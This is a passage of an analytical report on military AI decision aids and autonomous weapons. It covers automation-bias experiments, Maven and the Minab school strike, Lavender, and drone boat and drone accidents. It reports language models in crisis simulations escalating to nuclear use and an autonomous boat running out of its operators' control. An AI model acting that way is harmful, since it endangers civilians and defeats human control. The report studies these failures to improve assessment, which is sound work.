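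The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. According to the recordings, the plane was climbing and sending a type of identification code that airliners use. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them, and one had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort it without realising.

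*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, goes too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. Aegis gave the crew data from which they could have worked this out, but military aircraft can send the same type of code as the airliner did, and the crew had to make the identification. The display also gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a battle. A different display might have saved the plane without any improvement in the radar.

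On the night of 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald crossed the path of the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and seven sailors died in the collision. The Navy's report found that the watch had not properly adjusted the radars, had no lookout on the side the Crystal was approaching from, and did not use the Automatic Identification System, through which commercial ships broadcast their positions. The officer in charge of the watch didn't call the captain or radio the other ship.

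An assessor can test for the Vincennes problem with an exercise in which users expect an attack but the data show something harmless. To test for the Fitzgerald problem, the assessor needs to find out whether anyone looks at the aid on a night when nothing seems wrong, which a demonstration with an attentive crew wouldn't reveal.

### Experiments on following advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to identify each plane.

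In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Participants with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with a peak of 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised this chance by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7.

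These figures measure reliance more than bias, because switching was sometimes the right thing to do. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the planes apart may be sensible to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier sample. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants had enough visual information to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%.

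The percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, which would make them too reassuring. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets missed about 8% of errors and civilians about 18% (catch rates of about 92% and 82%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is a poor estimate of how often officers distrust good advice because, judging from the totals, it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

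The 92% is probably close to a best case, because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst working through a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission. The cadets were not experienced officers, although they had done much better in practice than the civilians, with 77% right against 52%.

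People did much worse in a simulated drone task described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or allies, then had to identify them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot gave randomly chosen answers. When its answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. They could not look at the marked images again. The task differed from the earlier study in other ways too, but being unable to check is a likely reason for much of the worse performance.

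A more accurate aid can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose one aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its wary users catch 90% of them, so 10 get through. A better aid makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, but its users trust it more and catch 60%, so 16 get through. An assessor can't assume that users will catch the same share of errors in a better version as they did in the old one.

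### Language models as advisers

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy", built on a language model, that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed courses of action and sent commands to vehicles. They worry that users who talk to such a program in ordinary language will treat it like a human companion and give it tasks that nobody has validated it for.

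Researchers have mostly tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models one at a time, with each playing the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

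These results are alarming, but they don't show what would happen if a model advised a human, because the models were making the decisions themselves, in games built around the possibility of nuclear war. A general would probably reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, but is more likely to accept a slightly too aggressive recommendation about where to send a patrol ship.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison because people also played its wargame. In it, 214 national security experts and language models simulating teams of these experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily.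 Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff officer who asks a model to argue both sides may therefore get much less disagreement than they expect.

Advice can also change with the wording of a question. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked models for free-form responses to a military crisis and found substantial inconsistency, even between answers to prompts that meant the same thing. An assessor can easily test for this by asking several officers to describe the same situation in their own words and comparing the recommendations. The officers should also write down their own options before opening the tool, because a commander who sees three well-written plans may not notice that the tool has left out a fourth.

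Better models may be more consistent, but some military questions will still have no certain answer. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss. A model with enough data could learn that a coin lands heads half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. They advise extra scrutiny of any prediction that doesn't rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data. A forecast of whether a government will back down therefore needs more scrutiny than a forecast of where a missile will land.

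### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The public debate about AI targeting came to centre on two decision aids that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

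According to these officers, the military approved wider use of Lavender after a check of several hundred cases found that it was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Confirming this would not catch any man listed by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours.

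The Israeli military rejected this account. It told *+972* that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) cites the newspaper's earlier investigation, which found multiple strikes that had mistakenly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas, but this doesn't establish how often Lavender was responsible.

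Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the review records. The disagreement about commanders is the most useful part for an assessor. If a commander decides that a 10% error rate is acceptable, an analyst who approves a weak recommendation may be following the rules, and training the analyst to resist automation bias won't help. The assessor needs to see the rule for accepting an output and also test the people who apply it.

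### Maven in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

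Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Bloomberg that AI helped to screen incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification (reprinted in Jewish World Review). Officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation described a greater role for AI. Maven combined more than 150 sources of data and came between the original intelligence and the later reviews. It cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

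The role of the language model inside Maven is less clear. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly because "target" can mean either a place that deserves an analyst's attention or a building that a commander has approved for attack.

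There is little public evidence of Maven's accuracy in the war. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate was under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Because these figures predate the war and measure object recognition, they can't be used to estimate how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes.

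### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the cause of the Iran school strike or any role AI played in it. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, KEYT reports. In mid-October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The military had still not explained the strike in late November, according to the Russian site 72news.ru's summary of an article in *The Atlantic* (2026).

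The only information about the investigation comes from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI had contributed. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main military database still classified it as a Guard facility. Staff loaded it into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

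Evidence that the site had changed was not hard to find. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and Google Earth showed a play area as early as that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they are right, this was an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment couldn't measure. The officials did not say that a model had misclassified the school as a base. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

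Other accounts put more of the blame on people. In March, sources told Semafor that the error was human (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Three sources later told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). It is unclear whether these alerts were in Maven. If they were, it is harder to accept the claim that people were waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the alerts covered only the age of the intelligence.

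The evidence so far shows at most that a decision aid passed on a human error faster than the remaining checks could catch it, and that some users may have mistaken the aid for one of those checks. This should worry an assessor more than a misread image would, because no test of Maven's image recognition would have revealed the problem.

### The case for decision aids

People made terrible targeting mistakes before they had software like Maven. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified the target. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to combine radar, radio and identification signals during a gunfight, and software that pointed out that the aircraft was climbing steadily might have helped them. Taking decision aids away would leave commanders with the same amount of information and fewer people able to read it in time.

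Decision aids can save a great deal of work. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers output and speed, so it doesn't show that the 20 people made fewer mistakes. Commanders could use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and they seem to have used it to attack more targets on the first day of the Iran war.

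Decision aids could also improve collateral damage estimates, which are forecasts of how many civilians an attack might harm. In CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that compares the images behind an estimate with newer ones and warns of any change. This might have revealed the walls and playground in Minab. The software is only a proposal in their report, with no measured reduction in casualties.

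After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but their reliability is hard to judge without knowing how many anomalies they missed and how many false alarms they raised. Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab is still high, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by 72news.ru.

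### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The West Point results are the best evidence for training, but they don't prove that it works. The cadets differed from the civilians in ability, motivation and experience as well as training, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could lead people to rely on it too much, since reliance was highest among people who knew a little about it.

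Training should show operators the aid's mistakes. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated control system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, so a force that relies on such training has to measure whether it works.

There are strong reasons to limit a decision aid's scope, but such limits have had little direct testing in military use. Probasco and colleagues recommend a defined set of tasks for each tool, partly to guard against distribution shift. Users also need to know the limits. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that staff who use such tools often come to a different understanding of what the tools do. An assessor can ask ten users what the aid checks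 and compare their answers with the contract.

The evidence on displayed uncertainty is mixed. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% for the other adviser, while the description had almost no effect on comparable civilians. Trained users seem to pay attention to such labels, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. A display that overstates an aid's reliability may therefore mislead careful users most.

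A confidence score also doesn't account for errors in the data the model was given. Software can give a 99% confidence score to a match between a building and its database entry when the entry is ten years out of date. The display should show the date and source of the information behind each recommendation, and the system should block some outputs until someone renews the intelligence. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, a warning that can be dismissed is too weak for users in a hurry.

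Independent checks have better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output for themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Analysts could check independently by recording a judgement from the original image before the recommendation appears. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, but neither experiment tested whether the order helped.

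Like a second classifier, a second reviewer has to use different information to be an effective check. Two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of errors let 4% through, but up to 20% can get through if both rely on the same outdated file. American targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders, but additional approvals add little if everyone relies on the same entry.

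Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had specialists who mapped the civilian surroundings of a target and looked for less dangerous ways to attack it. They might have supplied a separate view, but none of them reviewed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. The officials who described the investigation couldn't say whether such a review would have caught the mistake, so the case supports having one but doesn't show how much it would help.

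The force can measure its catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise, without telling the reviewers which they are. If they catch 40 out of 50, the rate is 80%, but with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The exercise should run at wartime speed, since a rate measured at ten targets a day is a poor guide to the rate at a thousand. It should also include correct recommendations that look suspicious, to measure how many the reviewers reject.

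Without incident records, nobody can tell which safeguard failed, though records don't prevent the first mistake. Fogarty could establish that Flight 655 was climbing, whatever the crew remembered, because Aegis had recorded its data. A modern aid should record the model version, the information it used, exactly what appeared on the screen, how long the user looked at it and what the user did next. It should record the same details for near misses, which are more common than disasters and easier to discuss openly. The findings then have to reach the people who use and test the system. Seven months after Minab, lawmakers in both houses of Congress were still trying to force the Pentagon to hand over its report.

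## Assessing autonomous functions

Training, clearer displays and planted errors all improve the judgement of a person who decides what to do with an output. An autonomous function acts on its output without such a person, so the assessor has to judge the machine, the instructions people gave it beforehand, and whatever means they still have of stopping it.

### Sensing, choosing and acting

An autonomous machine repeats a loop, often many times a second. Its sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to estimate where the machine is and what is near it. The software then selects an action, using either rules that an engineer wrote or a model trained on examples, and sends commands to the motors, rudder or weapon. The action changes the situation, and the sensors measure it again.

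A wrong command moves the machine, and it takes its next measurements from its new position. The control loop can correct a small steering error in its next cycle. But if the machine's estimate of its own position is wrong, every later command may take it further off course.

Users also have to decide earlier. Someone who activates a weapon for half an hour must judge beforehand what it could meet in that time. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, so a road that was empty at launch may not stay empty. The size of the area matters even more. Increasing the search radius from 5 km to 10 km increases the area the user has to know about from about 79 to 314 square kilometres.

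Errors can also repeat before anyone intervenes. Suppose a weapon can attack a new target every 10 seconds, and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to recognise a mistake and 20 more to stop the weapon. By then it will have attacked about six times. If jamming has cut the link, the supervisor can't stop it, and the attacks continue until the weapon runs out of targets, ammunition or fuel, or reaches a preset limit.

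Jamming is also the best military reason for autonomy, because a remotely controlled machine is useless without its link. ARI concludes that the cases for and against autonomous weapons depend on the same facts.

### Autonomy that doesn't use force

Many autonomous functions only move things or point sensors. In 2026 the British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones intended for tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance, according to Dstl, the government's defence laboratory. Airbus has demonstrated a system that refuels several autonomous aircraft in one operation. Wood and colleagues think support functions like refuelling mostly raise the technical question of whether the system can do the job. They add that software which plans routes for groups of aircraft must also account for civilian planes and people on the ground.

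An assessor of autonomous movement should look mainly at collisions and border crossings. An autonomous supply system can also send ammunition to the wrong unit, which may leave soldiers without it when they need it. Errors in sensor control are harder to notice. If software sends every drone to follow one suspicious boat, nobody is watching the rest of the harbour, and a commander may take the lack of alarms there as a sign that it is safe.

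### The drone boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California show how autonomous movement can go wrong even without an enemy. Both involved the GARC, a 16-foot uncrewed boat from BlackSea Technologies. The fullest account of the earlier accident is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

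On 23 June, support boats were towing several GARCs out of a harbour, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. One GARC's autonomy mode came on while the tow line was still attached. Its instructions were to stay 80 metres from every other object. The GARC sped away, swerved from side to side on the end of the line and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. He had no way of taking control of the GARC. It then turned and headed quickly towards him, until another captain put his own boat in between and a third boat picked the man up. The incident lasted three minutes, and he escaped without serious injury.

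Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible rule on the open sea, but the GARC could never follow it on a short tow line. The software therefore probably kept issuing commands to move away. The rule doesn't explain why the GARC turned back, which remains unclear.

A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. This fits the Navy's statement, reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025), that an "inadvertent command" was to blame. But *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who said software failures had contributed to both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers.

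In the June accident, one mistaken message was enough to remove the lock, and the captain, who was in the greatest danger, had no stop control. These facts matter more to an assessor than the human error. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These are good changes, but the display wouldn't have let the captain stop the boat.

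A few weeks later, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one of them stalled because of a software fault. While officials were trying to fix the fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so it isn't clear why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats, including the GARC in the June accident.

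Calculating an accident rate from the two accidents would require the number of hours the boats had run. The accidents show that tests should include towing, stalled boats nearby and accidental commands, as well as the boat's intended mission.

In July 2026 US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to attack a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). That month a Navy unit also hit a decommissioned ship with a GARC carrying explosives. Neither attack is evidence that engineers have solved the problems of 2025. Operators can steer a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) describes sailors driving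 the boat into the hull. If they steered it manually all the way, the exercise tested the warhead and the remote control but not the autonomy.

### Drones that finish an attack after losing their link

In Ukraine, jamming has made autonomy in the use of force a practical need. In the simplest arrangement, an operator flies a drone by video and locks it onto a vehicle. The drone's software then finds the same vehicle in each new camera image and steers towards it, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. According to RBC-Ukraine, interceptor drones similarly fly on by themselves once an operator has locked onto an incoming drone.

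In early 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight of engagement decisions as critical. Partial autonomy was already useful. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. Only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had this guidance, but the military reportedly wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought that year.

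Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that by September 2026 the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, had just run their first large trial of such guidance to a single standard. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

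Three attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a good drone from a mediocre one. If a drone's true hit rate is *p*, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, while one that hits 90% of the time passes about 97% of the time. The published scenario mentions no civilian or friendly vehicles, so a pass shows that the drone can hit a vehicle, but not that it would avoid hitting the wrong one.

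The ministry says that a human decides on the use of AI guidance. This is a strong safeguard if the human picks the vehicle and the drone then follows it for a few hundred metres, but a much weaker one if the human only picks an area. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), an expert explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. He warns that an error during a 200 km flight alone could make a drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians. An assessor therefore needs to know when the human chose the target and how much the drone could still change afterwards.

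### Russian drones over Kyiv

Russia appears to have gone further. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has reported that it has probably fielded a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat, and she discusses the claim on The AI Policy Podcast (*Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*). Kryzhanivska (December 2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces had struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

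Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that jamming over Kyiv was forcing Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). In Vlasti.net's summary of a *Financial Times* report, he described two ways a jammed drone might behave: its standard program makes it keep looking for a target while it has fuel, whereas another makes it strike wherever it happens to be. The summary says that such a drone could attack any building in the city. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports him saying that electronic warfare can't shoot the drones down or redirect them.

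On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in a residential district of Kyiv, killing at least four people. Another hit an apartment block and killed one. The reports don't establish how either drone came to hit its building, so these deaths don't prove that target recognition failed. Russia also kills civilians with weapons that don't select their own targets, such as the cruise missile that killed six people at a bus station in Kharkiv on 2 December.

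Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, offers better evidence of technical failure. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports him as saying that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, though he gives no rate. Even without a rate, Beskrestnov's description should worry an assessor. If a drone responds to jamming by attacking something else, the defenders may save the intended target but endanger people nearby. Programmers decide what the drone does after it loses its link, and this behaviour needs its own risk rating.

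### How mistaken attacks and escalation happen

Lewis's list of common causes comes from incidents in which people did the shooting. The right-hand column of the table extends each cause to an autonomous weapon.

| Cause | What happened in past incidents | How a machine could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fratricide:** poor coordination | Someone knew the target was friendly but didn't tell the shooter | A new patrol route never reaches the weapon's database |
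| **Fratricide:** failed identification | Equipment failed or didn't match the sensor, such as an orange panel viewed in infrared | The weapon lacks the sensor needed to detect the friendly marking |
| **Fratricide:** poor awareness | Shooters didn't know where friendly troops were, or where they were themselves | Jamming shifts the weapon's estimate of its own position |
| **Civilian harm:** unseen civilians | People were inside a building, or arrived late, including rescuers after a first strike | The weapon attacks again without checking who has arrived |
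| **Civilian harm:** misidentification | Shooters misread behaviour, or confused civilians with a target whose path they crossed | The tracker follows the wrong vehicle after two pass each other |
| **Civilian harm:** impatience | Shooters didn't wait for a better time or place | The program fires as soon as its confidence passes a threshold |
| **Civilian harm:** unrecognised protected status | Shooters didn't recognise a hospital, an aid vehicle or a surrendering soldier | The model has no category for surrender |
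| **Escalation** | No incidents analysed; Lewis names force, border crossings and collisions as possible triggers | A navigation error takes a boat towards a foreign warship |

Several of these causes are failures to pass on information, and a better recognition model won't fix them. A soldier can call headquarters about something odd, but a machine can send headquarters a query only if its designers built in that function and the link is working.

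Protected status is harder to determine because it can depend on what someone is doing. A wounded soldier and one lying in ambush may look much the same from above. Soldiers on the ground make this mistake too, but they can shout to the person and learn something from the response.

Even an unarmed machine can start a confrontation, because escalation depends on what the other side thinks has happened. If the runaway GARC had been next to a foreign patrol boat, that boat's crew would have seen an American military vessel coming at them and couldn't have known that someone on a dock had sent the wrong message.

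### Nine safeguards applied to a port

Lewis offers nine ways to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons. He uses port defence to illustrate the second and third, and suggests experiments to test all nine in defending a ship or port. In this report's hypothetical version of the port example, a naval port uses shore sensors and armed uncrewed boats to stop attackers in explosive speedboats, but ferries and fishing boats also use the harbour.

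1. **Shape the environment.** In Iraq and Afghanistan, US troops at checkpoints shot civilians whom they mistook for insurgents. Short reaction times were one cause, so the forces changed where they placed their positions to gain time. The port could mark a closed zone with buoys and move its sensors further out.
2. **Shape the concept of operations.** The plan can start with a warning and an attempt to calm the situation, so that firing isn't the weapon's only response to an unknown boat.
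3. **Change the system's characteristics.** The navy has to buy boats with loudspeakers and lights for warnings, and with some way to disable another vessel before using lethal force. It is hard to add these after the boats arrive.
4. **Maintain awareness.** The port should track every vessel from the time it leaves its berth or enters the approaches. The moment before firing is too late to start working out who is who.
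5. **Change the mode of autonomy with the threat.** On an ordinary day a person approves every shot. During a mass attack the commander might let the boats fire without approval in the closed zone.
6. **Supervise.** A watch officer needs one map showing the uncrewed boats, friendly patrols and civilian traffic. If a ferry leaves late and enters the area, the officer can suspend the weapons there.
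7. **Limit the effects.** The boats could carry weapons with a small area of effect, and their software could forbid firing towards the ferry terminal.
8. **Accept risk to the machine.** An uncrewed boat can approach the stranger for a closer look. If the stranger explodes, the port loses a boat.
9. **Plan for lost contact.** Lewis suggests that a weapon could return to a set position or begin another task. In a port this would let an attacker send the guards home with a jammer. It would be better for the boats to stay and block the channel without firing, while shore weapons remain under human control through a cable.

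The ninth measure is nearly the opposite of practice in Ukraine, where forces let drones carry on autonomously when the drones lose their link. The difference is understandable, because if jamming stops every attack, the enemy will jam constantly. A force that chooses a cautious routine has to accept that some missions will fail, and a developer who promises both full effectiveness under jamming and full human control is promising too much.

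Each measure leaves less time for the others. A speedboat at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second, so if sensors detect it 3 km from the pier, the port has about 194 seconds before it arrives. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to identify the speedboat, 45 to warn it and wait for a response, 60 to send an uncrewed boat for a closer look, and 30 for a human to decide. This leaves 39 seconds to disable the speedboat.

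At a detection range of 1 km the port has only 65 seconds, which is enough to identify and warn the boat but leaves no time for the other steps. At 45 knots even the 3 km range gives only about 130 seconds, 25 fewer than these steps need. The assessor should ask for such a timeline before crediting any of the safeguards, because a warning is of little use if nobody has time to obey it.

Lewis doesn't report how much any of the nine measures reduces mistakes by autonomous weapons. He bases them on experience with human forces, so they are sensible starting points for experiments. He also accepts that the laws of war allow a higher risk of unintended harm when the military need is greater. The port's limits can therefore be looser during a real attack, but somebody should set those wartime limits beforehand.

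CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* recommends that the US military begin with lower-risk uses of autonomy, such as defending a ship at sea against missiles and torpedoes, or operating underwater. Few civilians are nearby in either case. The Navy could learn which safeguards work in these settings before relying on them in a busy port.

### Whether an unmanned machine can be safer

Lewis's eighth measure contains the most attractive argument for autonomous weapons. Soldiers have killed some civilians in what they believed was self-defence. A machine can wait and move closer at the risk of being destroyed, so it doesn't need to shoot at a car just because the car might contain a bomb.

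Some good evidence supports the argument. The checkpoint shootings show that fear and having little time to react can lead to deaths. In Afghanistan, US special operations forces re-examined how they chose targets in response to concern about civilian casualties. Afterwards, their rate of civilian casualties fell and their rate of successful missions rose. This is evidence that a more careful force can also be more effective, though the changes were to procedures for decisions made by people.

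Autonomy can also reduce misses. If remotely controlled drones hit 20% of the time and AI guidance raised this to 70%, ten hits would take about 14 drones instead of 50, and about four would miss instead of 40. This could save lives where misses land among houses, but it would not protect people inside a vehicle that the operator chose by mistake.

CNA expects that forces will face swarms too numerous or fast for people to control the defences in real time. A rule requiring human approval for each shot could then leave a ship's crew unprotected. The objection that a human might have made a better decision is weak if no human could have decided in time.

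But a machine will wait only if it is programmed to. The jammed Russian drones have no life to protect either, yet according to Beskrestnov, their standard program uses their remaining fuel to look for something else to hit. The endurance that would let a weapon wait for a civilian to leave can also give it more time to find the wrong target. An assessor should therefore not count the ability to wait as a safety benefit unless the weapon is programmed to use it that way.

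In the port, a drone boat that waits too long may endanger people as well as itself, because an attacker could reach a ship full of sailors. A commander with only a few expensive boats may also be less willing to sacrifice one for a better look at an unidentified vessel. Reuters put Ukraine's drone boats at close to $250,000 each and the American ones at up to a few million dollars.

An autonomous system can't always identify an object by moving closer to it. In Stein and colleagues' tests, a detector often misclassified camouflaged vehicles even though most were near the camera. Moving closer can also look hostile. The crew of a foreign patrol boat may reasonably fire at an uncrewed vessel that keeps approaching to identify them.

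The strongest argument against autonomous weapons is that it is hard to know what they will do in surroundings where they haven't been tested. ARI points out that older defensive systems follow fixed rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. This makes it easier to find the fault and predict when it will happen again than it is with a trained model.

Wood and colleagues give an example of how limited the training can be. The developer of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises target recognition trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Played as video, 800,000 frames would last between about 3.7 and 9.3 hours, depending on the frame rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen pictures can be far more varied than continuous footage. But it is a useful warning against being reassured by large numbers, and the assessor should ask what the frames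 show.

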